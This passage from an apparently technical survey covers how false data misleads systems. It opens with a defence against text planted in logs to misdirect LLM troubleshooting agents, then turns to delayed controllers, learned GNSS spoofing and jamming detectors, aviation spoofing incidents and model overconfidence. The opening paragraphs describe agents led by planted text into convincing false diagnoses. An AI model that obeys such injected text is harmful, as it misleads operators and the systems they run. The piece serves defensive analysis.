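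The filter barely affected the agent's ordinary work, as the agent solved 17 of 36 test runs with it and 18 without it. But the 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a user typed. If a particular malformed request crashes a program, the agent may need the text that the filter removed. The filter also misses any entry point that the operator's test requests did not reach, and it does not protect against false data from a compromised tool or software supplier.

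Shah recommends limiting what the agent can do, which would help even if planted text gets through. An agent that can only read logs cannot change a system, and requiring human approval for every change gives a person the chance to notice a bad remedy. Approval is a weaker safeguard if the remedy looks convincing. Pasquini and colleagues observed that agents often made the attacker's false diagnosis more believable by adding correct details about the system.

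### Controllers that act on old observations

A delayed message can do harm even if nobody has altered it, particularly when a controller keeps correcting an error that it has already corrected. Suppose a drone is 1 metre to the right of its route and at each step moves back by half of its observed distance from the route. With current observations, the distance falls to 0.5 metres, then 0.25, and so on. If each observation is d steps old, the distance follows

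xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5·xₜ₋d

With a delay of three steps, the drone reaches the route after two steps but still acts on old observations that show it 1 metre to the right. It overshoots to 1.25 metres on the left, then 1.5 metres on the right, and the swings keep growing. With a delay of two steps, the swings die out. A small increase in delay can therefore make a stable controller unstable, whether a designer wrote its rule or a neural network learned it.

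A controller can allow for a known, fixed delay by remembering its own recent commands. If a drone has moved back half a metre since the last observation, its controller can subtract that from the observed distance. *CALF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) over networks, explains that adding the last d actions to the controller's input turns the delayed problem into an ordinary one. However, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the delay. With five possible actions and a delay of six steps, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 action histories for every observation.

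According to the same paper, shortcuts that avoid this growth work for short, fixed delays but fail when delays vary or messages go missing. Training a controller with delays makes it more robust, and a controller trained without them does much worse once they appear. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) also warns that random delays and losses can destabilise a controller designed for ideal conditions. Engineers can often calculate in advance how much delay or loss a conventional controller of a simple linear system can tolerate.

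Unlike ordinary packet loss, jamming removes many messages in a row. If a link loses 10 per cent of its messages at random, the chance of losing ten particular messages in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. On a link that carries 20 messages a second, a jammer can cause such a gap in half a second. If a learned drone controller was trained only with random losses, its training almost certainly included no such gap. If the controller repeats its last command during the gap, and that command was to turn at 20 degrees a second, the drone turns another 10 degrees without any new information.

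How a learned controller compares with a conventional one depends heavily on which conventional controller is used as the baseline. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) tests a learned controller on a robot arm that copies the movements of another arm, with total delays between 90 and 290 milliseconds. One of its two baselines is a standard controller that acts on the old observations without predicting the present, which the paper treats as the lower limit of performance. A learned controller could beat that baseline just by allowing for the delay, which a conventional controller with a prediction step can also do. For its study of packet loss, *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems* (2026) uses a stronger baseline called adaptive control, a conventional method that adjusts its own settings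 while it runs.

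## Learned detectors of GNSS jamming and spoofing

A false GNSS position or time does much less harm if a detector at the receiver flags it before other equipment uses it. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise jamming or spoofing from the many quantities that receivers calculate besides position and time. These learned detectors often score well above 90 per cent on recorded data. It is much less clear how well they would work with a new receiver, in another place or against an unfamiliar attack.

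### What a detector can observe

The table lists the main quantities a detector can take from the receiver. A detector could also compare the receiver's output with the vehicle's motion or an independent clock, but the detectors in this section use only the receiver's own data.

| Quantity | Possible sign of an attack | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signal power | sudden rise or fall | buildings also change it, and a careful attacker matches the real power |
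| Correlation shape | lopsided match between the signal and the receiver's own code | reflections cause similar distortion |
| Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion) | does not fit the satellite's and receiver's movement | an attacker can imitate it |
| Receiver clock | jumps or drifts more than its oscillator should | a slow attack looks like normal drift |
| Agreement between satellites | large residuals, or errors that are too similar | one cause is harmless reflections, and consistent forgeries leave small residuals |

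The errors in spoofed signals can be too similar because a spoofer usually sends all its signals from one transmitter with one clock. Genuine signals reach the receiver by different paths, so their errors are partly independent.

A receiver measures the correlation shape by comparing the incoming code with three copies of its own: one at the alignment it estimates (prompt), one slightly early and one slightly late. In this example, the early and late copies are each half a chip from the prompt one. (A chip is one element of the code and lasts about a microsecond in civil GPS.) A clean, aligned signal matches the early, prompt and late copies with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. If an equally strong false signal arrives half a chip late, with its carrier wave in step, it adds 0, 0.5 and 1. The totals are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the late match is three times as strong as the early one. The receiver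 shifts its copies later to restore the balance, which moves them out of alignment with the true signal.

### From one threshold to many measurements

The simplest detector raises an alarm when one quantity crosses a fixed limit. Engineers can easily check such a rule, but one quantity is often ambiguous. *Leveraging machine learning for the detection of structured interference* (Nabi, 2024) gives an example. Receivers have an automatic gain control, which reduces amplification when more radio power comes in. They also calculate a carrier-to-noise ratio, which compares a satellite's signal with the background noise. Jamming usually lowers both the gain and this ratio, whereas spoofing lowers the gain but may leave the ratio almost unchanged. A limit on the gain therefore cannot distinguish jamming from spoofing, and a limit on the ratio may miss spoofing.

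A designer can combine two such conditions by hand. With seven or fifteen quantities that influence one another, it is more practical to fit the rule to examples. Logistic regression, one of the simplest learned methods, calculates the probability of an attack from measurements x₁ to xₙ as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where training sets the weights w. An alarm at p > 0.5 is the same as an alarm when the weighted sum exceeds zero. This learned detector therefore still uses a threshold, but applies it to a combination of measurements. Other methods can draw curved boundaries between normal and attacked data.

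Nabi tested four classifiers on a recording from TEXBAT, a widely used set of spoofing scenarios from the University of Texas. In scenario 8, the attacker receives the real signal, guesses each data bit while the satellite is still sending it, and transmits a false copy. About 50 microseconds into each bit, the guess is almost always right. This attack can get past signed navigation messages because the attacker reproduces the unpredictable bits without knowing the secret key.

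The attacker also matched the power of the real signals, so the carrier-to-noise ratio dipped only slightly. But the strengths of the early, prompt and late matches changed abruptly, and Nabi used only these three numbers as inputs to the classifiers. Logistic regression and a support vector machine both reached an F1 score of 0.94, while the other two methods scored 0.91 and 0.88. Logistic regression raised no false alarms in the test and missed 8.1 per cent of the spoofed samples.

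A weighted sum of three numbers did as well here as the more flexible support vector machine, so there was probably little complicated structure to learn. The paper compares the four classifiers with one another but not with a hand-set limit on the same three numbers, so it shows that the correlation shape is informative but not that learning was necessary.

### False time at Jammertest

Jammertest is a yearly event on the Norwegian island of Andøya where researchers and companies can expose their equipment to real jamming and spoofing outdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of GNSS Timing Spoofing and Detection Using Machine Learning* (Safi, Kuusniemi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a recording from the 2024 event. A spoofer sent false signals that were 15 minutes ahead of the true time to a stationary receiver whose check of Galileo's signatures was switched off. The spoofer increased its power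 every two minutes.

The spoofing affected the receiver's position before its time. While the spoofer was still below full power, the reported position shifted about 1,200 metres east and 400 metres south within a minute. The receiver accepted the false time only after the spoofer had been at full power for 34 seconds, kept it for just under two minutes, and recovered about 10 seconds after the spoofer stopped. The carrier-to-noise ratio was of little use for detecting the spoofing, because the signals from most satellites disappeared instead of becoming stronger.

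The receiver's own validity flag worked much better. This flag, included in each position and time message, marks the solution as valid or invalid, and it marked the whole period of false time as invalid. It also began switching between the two before the time jumped, which could serve as an early warning. The manufacturer keeps the method behind the flag secret, according to *GNSS Timing Spoofing Detection* (Safi, 2025), a master's thesis on the same recording. The flag would also read invalid indoors or in a tunnel, so it can't identify spoofing as the cause.

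Safi and colleagues propose using the validity flag first and a learned detector second. The detector is an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen measurements. Unusual samples tend to end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. The method can therefore look for anomalies without training on labelled attacks, although the team used labelled data to choose its settings. The detector used up to 15 measurements from the receiver, excluding the validity flag.

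According to the paper, the flag provides a first warning that takes little computation, and the Isolation Forest fills a gap of about two minutes at the height of the attack, when the receiver sent very few messages. But the thesis reports 5,235 messages in a recording of 5,234 seconds, or one a second with none missing. The gap may appear because Safi plotted the flags against the time stated in the messages. During the attack that time was 15 minutes ahead, so the messages would have fallen outside the plotted period. If so, there was no gap to fill, and the flag alone covered the entire attack.

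The learned stage could still help if the receiver's own check failed, which laboratory tests of timing receivers showed can happen with 100-nanosecond delays. The Jammertest recording provides little evidence of that benefit. While its time was false, the receiver had raw data from at most two satellites, fewer than the four it needs for a solution. A rule that raises an alarm below four satellites would probably have found the same two minutes. The Isolation Forest may therefore have detected the loss of signals more than the false time.

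If either the flag or the learned detector can raise an alarm, the learned detector can catch attacks that the flag misses, but the false alarms of both add up. Safi and colleagues also suggest a version for small devices in which the learned detector runs only after the flag reports a problem. This saves computing power and can filter out some of the flag's false alarms, but the learned detector does not run on attacks that leave the flag valid.

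### How many false alarms in a day

On the test data, the Isolation Forest caught all 14 spoofed samples and raised 2 false alarms on 4,695 normal ones. The paper reports this as a specificity of 99.96 per cent. At one sample a second there are 86,400 samples in a day, so the same rate would give

86,400 × 2 / 4,695 ≈ 37 false alarms a day.

The paper does not state the actual sampling rate. The 4,709 test samples were 20 per cent of the data, which implies about 23,500 samples in total. If these samples covered the whole recording, the rate was about 4.5 a second. At that rate, the detector would raise about 166 false alarms a day if every sample could trigger one.

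Two false alarms are also too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the samples were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 133 false alarms a day at one sample a second. The team removed extreme values from its data. If it did this in the test set, it may have removed some of the normal samples most likely to cause a false alarm.

Real attacks are rare at most sites, so even a low false alarm rate is a problem. At 37 false alarms a day, a site would get about 13,400 a year. If one two-minute attack occurred that year and the detector flagged every second of it, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

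A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. At this rate, three in a row would occur about once in 400 years if false alarms were independent, but a reflection from a parked lorry can disturb many consecutive samples, so the real improvement would be much smaller. Measuring it requires running the detector on normal signals for weeks, so a recording of less than an hour and a half is too short.

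### When the test resembles the training

All 14 spoofed test samples came from the same two minutes of a single attack, as did the spoofed samples the team used to tune the detector. Catching all 14 therefore shows only that the detector recognised other moments of an attack it had been tuned on.

This is a form of data leakage, in which the test data contain information the detector had during development. Nabi's test has a similar weakness. It took samples from one satellite channel in one recording, shuffled them, and used 80 per cent for training and the rest for testing. The receiver software was set to 500 outputs a second, so neighbouring samples were probably 2 milliseconds apart. With a random split like this, a test sample has a 96 per cent chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

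Munir's master's thesis, *Machine Learning Based Strategy to Detect Meaconing attacks in GNSS* (2026), measures how much leakage between satellites can matter. It uses a 480-second recording from a Finnish research institute, in which a replay of genuine signals begins after 155 seconds. Munir divided each satellite's data into one-second windows and calculated seven measurements for each window, including signal power, Doppler variation and correlation shape.

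When windows from the same satellites appeared in both training and test sets, accuracy was about 94 per cent. When the test set contained only satellites that were absent from training, accuracy fell to about 52 per cent. A detector that labelled every window an attack would have scored about 68 per cent, because 68 per cent of all windows came from the attack. The classifier had apparently learned what was normal for particular satellites. For example, a satellite low in the sky has a weaker and noisier signal than one overhead.

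Munir's remedy was to subtract each satellite's own average over the first 120 seconds:

x̃ = x − μ

where x is a measurement and μ that satellite's average before the attack. The classifier then looks for changes from the usual level instead of unusual levels. Over 20 different divisions of the satellites into training and test groups, average accuracy rose to 93.3 per cent, with a range from 79 to 99 per cent. The detector caught 91 per cent of attacked windows on average and raised false alarms on 1.9 per cent of normal ones. At one window a second, that would be about 1,660 false alarms a day for each satellite, before any rule that requires several in a row.

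A single alarm threshold can also fail, as it did for one satellite. The classifier ranked this satellite's attacked windows above most of its normal ones, but every attacked window scored below the standard threshold, so the classifier caught none of them. With a different threshold it caught about 91 per cent. Choosing that threshold requires examples of an attack on the same satellite, which an operator would not normally have.

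Subtracting a baseline removes the differences between satellites but not the changes that happen over time. Every normal window in this recording comes before every attacked one, so anything else that changed over the eight minutes, such as a satellite's height in the sky or the temperature of the equipment, could help the classifier separate the two groups. Testing on unseen satellites does not rule this out, because all of them were recorded at the same time. A long recording without an attack would show whether the detector also reacts to ordinary drift. The method also needs up to two minutes of genuine signal from each satellite, which it can't get for one that rises during an attack.

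Some data sets make shortcuts even easier to learn. *GNSS/GPS Spoofing and Jamming Identification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Soleimani and Soleimani, 2025) describes a spoofing data set with 13 columns, including the satellite's number, the receiver's time and the time of the week. If the attacks cover only certain satellites or periods, a classifier could identify them from these columns without learning anything about spoofing.

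### When an attack begins

A supervised detector needs a label for each sample, but it is often unclear when an attack starts. At Jammertest, the spoofer had been transmitting for 26 minutes when the receiver's time jumped. The receiver's recording covers about 13 of those minutes, including the false movement. But the test set contained only 14 spoofed samples, so the team probably labelled most of that period as normal. An alarm during the false movement would then have counted as a false alarm, even though the spoofer was affecting the receiver.

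The right label depends on what the alarm is for. An operator who wants to find a transmitter needs an alarm as soon as it begins to transmit, while one who only uses the receiver's time may not care until the time is wrong. In TEXBAT's scenario 8, the false signal enters at 110 seconds but doesn't begin to pull the receiver away until 136 seconds, so the 26 seconds in between could reasonably have either label.

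Munir looked for the start of the attack in the receiver data. Sudden changes in signal power and code tracking appeared between 155 and 164 seconds, depending on the satellite, and the thesis uses 155 seconds for all satellites. Some early windows labelled as attacks may therefore have looked normal. Most of one classifier's errors were close to this transition.

One of Munir's stricter tests, which kept training and test periods separate, excluded data from just after the attack began. Judging by the number of windows in the test, it left out about 14 seconds per satellite. This avoids training on doubtful labels, but it also removes the period in which a detector would have to react to protect the equipment. The test's 95 per cent accuracy for GPS therefore applies mainly to an attack that is already established.

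### New surroundings and unfamiliar attacks

Even a perfect split of one recording into training and test data cannot show how well a detector works elsewhere. Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2024) tested this for jamming in *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization*. They recorded 42,592 short snapshots of radio signals in a large hall, where a signal generator produced six types of interference. For some recordings, they placed absorbing walls between or around the generator and the antenna. Neural networks then classified images of how each signal's frequencies changed over time.

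The team compared 129 networks and chose ResNet18 for closer study because it was fairly small and consistently among the best image classifiers. The tests under changed conditions appear to have used only this network, so they do not show how the other 128 would have performed. When the training and test sets contained the same kinds of interference, ResNet18 identified the type correctly 99.88 per cent of the time. With interference of unfamiliar bandwidth, its accuracy was still 96.15 per cent. Its accuracy in classifying the jammer's power fell from 86 to 56 per cent.

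Changing the surroundings had a much larger effect. After training in the open hall, the network classified only 34 per cent of snapshots correctly in the arrangement with the strongest absorption. Heublein and colleagues attribute this to the interfering signal being almost completely lost behind the walls. Part of the failure therefore comes from a lack of information, and interference that weak might not disturb a receiver much either. But a network trained on another heavily screened arrangement classified 98 per cent of the same snapshots correctly, so the weak signals still contained usable traces. That network also classified 97 per cent of the open-hall snapshots correctly, so training on difficult conditions transferred to easy ones much better than the reverse.

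Only 576 of the snapshots contain no interference, so the data set is much better suited to distinguishing types of jamming than to estimating false-alarm rates. It contains no spoofing. The paper reports that a model trained indoors worked outdoors in an area without reflections, but gives no figures.

Unfamiliar attacks cause a similar drop. According to Safi's review, Iqbal and colleagues detected more than 99 per cent of attacks with five classifiers trained on TEXBAT data. On TEXBAT's scenario 7, in which the attacker aligns the false carrier waves with the real ones, classifiers trained on examples of attacks detected only 36 per cent. A network trained only on genuine signals, which raised an alarm at anything it could not reproduce well, detected 98 per cent. It also raised false alarms 2.5 per cent of the time, or about 2,160 a day at one decision a second. Training only on normal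 data can therefore help detect new attacks, but such a detector may also raise an alarm at a new building or antenna.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacker did not adapt to the detector in any of these tests. Scenario 8 comes closest, because its attacker works around a known defence, the signed navigation message. But its designers recorded it years before Nabi trained the classifiers, so it cannot show how an attacker would respond to them. Heublein and colleagues used a signal generator with fixed types of interference, and the Jammertest spoofer followed a published schedule.

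Safi describes one experiment in which Ma and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to send false positions to a drone. The program tracked the drone by radar and learned to divert it while staying below the detection limits, without knowing the settings of the drone's Kalman filter. This shows that an attacker can learn to evade fixed limits, but not whether the same approach would work against a learned detector of radio signals.

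In the power-grid experiments, a neural network missed most of the false data that an attacker had designed with knowledge of its internals, which suggests that GNSS detectors could be evaded too. A GNSS attacker has a harder task in that they cannot change the detector's inputs directly from outside. The receiver calculates those inputs from a mixture of real and false signals that also depends on distance, reflections and the antenna. But many detectors would run on receivers that anyone can buy, so an attacker could rehearse against the same model and keep only the attacks that cause no alarm. A convincing test would let the attacker rehearse in this way, then measure how often the detector still raises an alarm and how large an error the attacker can cause without one.

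## How learned systems and rule-based equipment fail differently

Engineers often defend rule-based equipment by arguing that it fails visibly and predictably, while a learned system fails silently, producing a wrong output without an alarm. They give three reasons: rules contain explicit validity checks, so bad data trigger a warning; designers know how a rule responds to an error because they wrote the formula; and a learned model produces an output for every input, with a confidence that does not measure whether the input was valid.

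Civil aviation is a good test of the first two premises because nearly all of an airliner's navigation equipment is rule-based, and crews have reported thousands of encounters with jamming and spoofing.

### Validity checks that a false signal passes

The first premise holds fairly well for jamming. A receiver that loses its satellite signals cannot calculate a position, and OPSGROUP lists a GPS failure message and a caution from the terrain warning system among the usual signs for crews. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the effects of jamming as typically immediate and noticeable. The agency considers spoofing the greater risk because crews may not notice it at once. Crews receive no alert that distinguishes spoofing from jamming.

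A paper for an ICAO meeting explains that spoofed signals continue to look valid to the receiver. A check for impossible jumps could still expose them. Such a check might accept a new position z only if

|z − x| ≤ v·t + m

where x is the last trusted position, v the aircraft's highest speed, t the time since that position and m a margin for ordinary error. At 250 metres a second, an airliner moves 250 metres between two positions one second apart, so a false position 100 kilometres away fails. After ten minutes of jamming the limit has grown to 150 kilometres, and the same false position passes. The ICAO paper describes attacks that jam first and so destroy the recent data a receiver would need to notice the jump.

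Even an explicit accuracy label can be wrong. On 2 December 2025, GPS fault messages appeared several times as an Airbus A319 descended towards Bacău in Romania, but the navigation system still showed "HIGH ACCURACY". The aircraft ended up about 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) to the right of the radio beam that marks the runway's centre line. After a terrain warning, the crew climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked the controller for headings and landed. *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from France's accident investigators, the BEA, gives these details from preliminary Romanian information.

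An accuracy label of this kind normally means the navigation computer's estimate of its own error is within a set limit. If that estimate relies on false data, it can be small while the true error is several kilometres. A Kalman filter has the same defect that was attributed to learned models in the third premise. In the earlier worked example, the filter's variance fell by 90 per cent after it accepted a false position.

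### False terrain warnings

Other failures are impossible to miss, but the alarm names the wrong problem. Airliners carry a terrain warning system with two main parts. One uses a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly. The other looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and altitude, usually from GNSS, with a stored map of the terrain. In simplified form, the second part raises an alarm when

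h < g + s

where h is the altitude the system has calculated, g the highest ground on the path ahead and s a safety margin.

The Guardian's *Flying in the new age of conflict* describes a flight at 38,000 feet above Israel on which the cockpit clock began to run backwards and the instruments showed an altitude of 1,500 feet. Seconds later the terrain alarm sounded, but the crew had prepared for this and took no action. At a reported altitude of 1,500 feet, any ground above that height triggers the alarm, so it was correct for the data it received. Tong and Churchill (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, report a similar "pull up" alert in a Boeing 777 at 32,000 feet over Pakistan.

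A pilot at cruising altitude can recognise a false ground warning as absurd, but a pilot near the ground may not have time to check it. In 2019 an Airbus A320 was on its final approach to Larnaca in Cyprus, on a clear day, when its warning system indicated that the ground was dangerously close. GPS data had placed the aircraft far lower than it was. The pilot climbed to 8,000 feet and landed on the second attempt. This account comes from a review of Katherine Dunn's book *Little Blue Dot* on the website of the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA). The review does not specify whether jamming or spoofing caused the error. The false altitude points to spoofing, but EASA cautions that crews have seen jamming produce effects that resemble spoofing, and vice versa.

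Cyprus saw many more such incidents in 2024. *Cyprus’ 2024 GNSS jamming / spoofing Experiences* (Theophilou, 2025) describes ten of them from the country's air traffic control records. In April an Airbus A321 was descending through 2,100 feet with the runway in sight and clearance to land. After a terrain warning, the crew climbed at about 4,600 feet a minute without first telling the controller. They aimed for 6,000 feet and overshot by 400. The published altitude for an abandoned landing there is 2,000 feet. Three Boeing 737s made similar climbs, two of them after a terrain warning, and overshot by 200 to 1,400 feet.

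The most dangerous of these climbs took place over the sea, when an Airbus A319 at 37,000 feet responded to a false terrain warning. It rose to 37,400 feet while another aircraft approached from the opposite direction at 38,000, leaving 600 feet between them instead of the required 1,000. EASA points out that a "pull up" warning takes priority over a traffic alert. This order makes sense when both warnings are reliable, but it also means a false terrain warning can take priority over an alert about a real traffic conflict.

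Everyone in the cockpit hears a false terrain warning caused by GPS spoofing, but the warning doesn't tell the crew that the aircraft's position data is false. Repeated false warnings also make crews less likely to respond. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024) warned that pilots were getting used to ignoring terrain warnings they had once always followed. The Bacău crew would have been wrong to ignore theirs, which appears to have been genuine, since the BEA notice lists "proximity to ground" among the events.

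OPSGROUP suggests switching off the look-ahead part at cruising altitude where the airline has approved it. This prevents false alarms there, but it can't solve the problem during an approach, when the system is most needed. False data can also suppress a warning. If the calculated altitude is too high, h stays above g + s while the aircraft descends towards a hill. A pilots' bulletin published by ALPA Japan says that genuine warnings may not occur, though it gives no example.

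### Known formulas, unexpected results

The second premise is true of many single devices. An engineer can calculate how far a clock error rotates a phasor, or how large a position error a Kalman filter will accept in a given state. But in an aircraft, dozens of devices use the same position and time, and the effect of an error depends on how the manufacturer connected them.

An Airbus presentation lists map shifts, uncommanded turns, inconsistent time predictions and functions that stop working among the effects of interference. One private jet in Theophilou's collection, whose only navigation source was GNSS, showed several warnings at once. Its position jumped to Tel Aviv, its route vanished from the display and the predicted fuel at its destination fell to zero, although the fuel in the tanks had not changed.

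In another case, an Airbus A320 took off from Larnaca and turned right, towards high ground and an arriving aircraft, instead of left over the sea. The crew had expected GPS trouble and had asked for a departure route that uses ground beacons. But changing the route did not remove the false position from the flight computer, which still gave them a right turn to join the new route. They asked the controller to confirm the direction.

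Clock errors spread in the same way. Controllers can send pilots text messages by data link, and the receiving equipment checks the time on each message to screen out old instructions. EASA lists discarded messages among the effects of false time. The check works as designed but rejects a genuine message because the equipment's clock is wrong. OPSGROUP therefore advises crews to set the aircraft clock to its internal source if they can.

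Ground equipment has similar weaknesses. In August 2024 every target in the western sector of the Cypriot radar display moved back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two targets near the edge of the airspace disappeared. Theophilou reports that the fault affected three of the five radars and that technicians traced it to the radars' GPS clocks. A radar measures an aircraft's position without GPS, but the software that combines measurements from several radars needs the time of each one.

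How long the effects last is also hard to predict. Older Airbus guidance told crews that normal navigation would usually return as soon as they left the affected area, and advised against switching GPS off. EASA's 2026 bulletin warns that an aircraft may be unable to use GNSS for the rest of the flight, or may show a misleading position later, for instance during approach. The OPSGROUP workgroup was most concerned about the terrain warning system, which it found does not work correctly after spoofing even when GPS coverage returns. The older advice was reasonable for jamming, but spoofing can leave false data stored in the equipment.

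Even equipment that doesn't use GNSS may be less dependable than expected. In August 2026 the crew of an Airbus A350 lost GNSS to jamming over the Red Sea and later noticed errors in the distances from ground radio beacons. They landed by sight on Réunion. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* gives no cause for the distance errors, and the investigation is still open.

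### The New Mexico crash

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance flew into the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Both pilots and both nurses on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the jamming but names no cause. The board said on 5 August that it had "not yet determined the probable cause or any contributing factors" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The final report is due in 2027, according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026).

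Two other accounts claim more than the NTSB's statement does. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) presents the preliminary report as the first in which the NTSB found jamming to be a factor. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* (2026), from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes the crash as apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor.

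According to the NTSB, the aircraft, a twin-engined Beech C90, left Roswell for Ruidoso at about 23:52. Shortly after midnight the controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. The crew first requested a GPS approach and then, because of the loss, one that uses radio beams from the ground.

At about 00:05 a supervisor asked the military to stop jamming, and the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to their normal rate by 00:07:34. A minute later the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso and could continue by sight. The controller cleared them to do so, and the aircraft turned towards the airport, which was on the other side of the mountains. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. The aircraft hit the mountainside five minutes later at about 9,950 feet. The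 sky was clear, but there was no moonlight.

Whatever the board eventually finds, the crew knew they had lost GPS. Their briefing contained a notice of the jamming, the pilot reported the failure, and the controller responded with headings. But the fallback was weaker than it looked, because the airport's automatic weather station was out of service and neither of its two instrument approaches was authorised without a local air pressure setting. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one of them had trouble identifying a ground beacon. In an Associated Press report republished by WTOP News, retired airline pilot John Cox said that losing GPS should not cause the loss of an aircraft and that there must be more to the accident.

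AOPA also links the jamming to a difference of about 600 feet between two recordings of the aircraft's altitude. The NTSB reports the difference without explaining it. One recording came from GPS, while aircraft normally broadcast an altitude based on air pressure, which reads too low in warm air. It was 19 degrees at Roswell that night, so a gap of several hundred feet could have occurred without interference.

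Jamming at the White Sands range, where the exercise took place, is sometimes meant to protect aircraft. Todd Humphreys of the Radionavigation Laboratory, who has taken part in GPS tests there, says that some of them use spoofing. The Army therefore placed strong jammers around the edge of the range to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civil aircraft. In effect, the Army chose a failure that is easy to notice over one that could go unnoticed, although this deprived those aircraft of GPS altogether.

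### What a model's confidence measures

The third premise concerns learned models, and for an ordinary classifier it is largely correct. Such a model calculates a score z for each class on its list and converts the scores into shares:

pₖ = e^zₖ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ)

The softmax function converts a network's scores into shares that add up to 1, and the largest share is the model's confidence. A network that can only answer "car", "pedestrian" or "empty road" therefore divides the whole total among these three, even if the input is forged. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first class 79 per cent, and scores of 4, 0 and 0 give it 96 per cent.

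A learned system can have high confidence in its output even when the input is unlike its training data. Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which make the network's scores change in straight-line pieces as the input changes. If an input keeps moving away from the training data in one direction, the scores eventually grow in proportion to the distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019) that the confidence then approaches 100 per cent in almost every direction.

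Engineers can calibrate a model so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. But calibration measured on one set of data may not hold on another. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods for estimating uncertainty on images with increasing noise, blur and other damage. Calibration worsened with every method as the damage increased, and good calibration on clean images usually did not carry over to damaged ones. Groups of separately trained networks did best overall, probably because their members tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The damage was not designed to fool the networks, so an attacker could make calibration even worse.

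Detectors were similarly overconfident about some of the phantom cars in the mirror and ATLAS experiments.

Missing data are harder still, because a detector attaches a score only to the objects it reports. If a laser removes a pedestrian's lidar points, the detector reports no pedestrian, so there is no low score to warn the planner. Similarly, if software replaces a missing wheel speed with zero before passing it to a model, the model receives the same value as it would from a parked car, unless the software also sends a missing-data marker that the model has learned to use.

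Some models can decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, the best policy for a calibrated model is to decline whenever its confidence is below

1 − c

With c = 0.1, the confidence limit is 90 per cent, so the model declines at 79 per cent and answers at 96. This helps with ambiguous inputs, but not with a forged input that raises the confidence to 96 per cent. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), Geifman and El-Yaniv instead train a separate output to decide when the network should answer. That output still learns from ordinary examples, so it may not recognise an attack.

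Checking whether the input resembles the training data is more promising than relying on the model's confidence in its answer. The network trained only on genuine GNSS signals did this and caught nearly all of an unfamiliar spoofing attack, though with many false alarms. Such a check fails when false data look more regular than real data, as AION did when the camera and lidar were delayed by the same amount.

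Language models can decline in words, but recognising an attack does not guarantee a safe response, as the LogJack tests showed.

### The same false input for both

Experiments that give both kinds of system the same false input are rare. The clearest is the power-grid study by Liu, Wu and Liu, in which generated meter readings evaded the residual test and almost completely evaded five learned detectors. Both kinds of system failed silently because neither checked for readings like these. The residual test flagged only readings that fit the grid model too poorly, and the detectors had learned to recognise a different attack.

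The rule and the detectors differed more in how they were repaired than in how they failed. The rule consisted of one number and one limit, so the researchers could see that the attack made the number too small, and they added a lower limit. The detectors' failures had no such visible explanation, and training a network to recognise the attack required labelled examples.

The table compares the two kinds of system in their usual form.

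| | Rule-based equipment | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the validity check sits | in written limits inside each device | mostly outside the model, in earlier software or a separate detector |
| Warning given | usually clear when a signal is lost; often absent or misleading when data are false but consistent | a confidence score for what the model reports, nothing for what it misses |
| Can engineers read the sensitivity from the design? | yes for one formula, rarely for a chain of devices | only near a given input; otherwise they have to test |
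| Does one error repeat across a fleet? | yes, in equipment with the same logic and a similar internal state | yes, in every copy of the model and sometimes in other models |
| Repair | change a limit, an input or a connection | retrain the model or add a check around it |
| Retest | the changed rule and everything that uses its output | the whole range of tests, because retraining can change any answer |

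The difference in sensitivity is one of degree. Engineers can calculate a Kalman filter's gain from two variances. They can calculate a similar factor for a neural network, but it varies with the input, so they can infer little about one picture of a pedestrian from the result for another.

Both learned systems and rule-based equipment can fail across a whole fleet, although identical equipment doesn't always fail together. When one of the Boeing 737s near Larnaca climbed because of a false warning, GPS interference did not affect the aircraft ahead of it or the one behind. Theophilou does not explain why, but possible reasons include differences in receivers, antennas and earlier routes. Copies of a neural network have the same weights, so they give the same answer to the same input, but two cars rarely receive exactly the same image.

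Faults in rule-based equipment are often easier to explain, but not necessarily quick to repair. The Cypriot radar operators responded at once by removing the GPS antennas from the radars, switching to internal clocks, synchronising these by hand and checking the results daily. But EASA still listed false terrain warnings in July 2026, seven years after the Larnaca approach, and relied largely on training and procedures to limit the danger.

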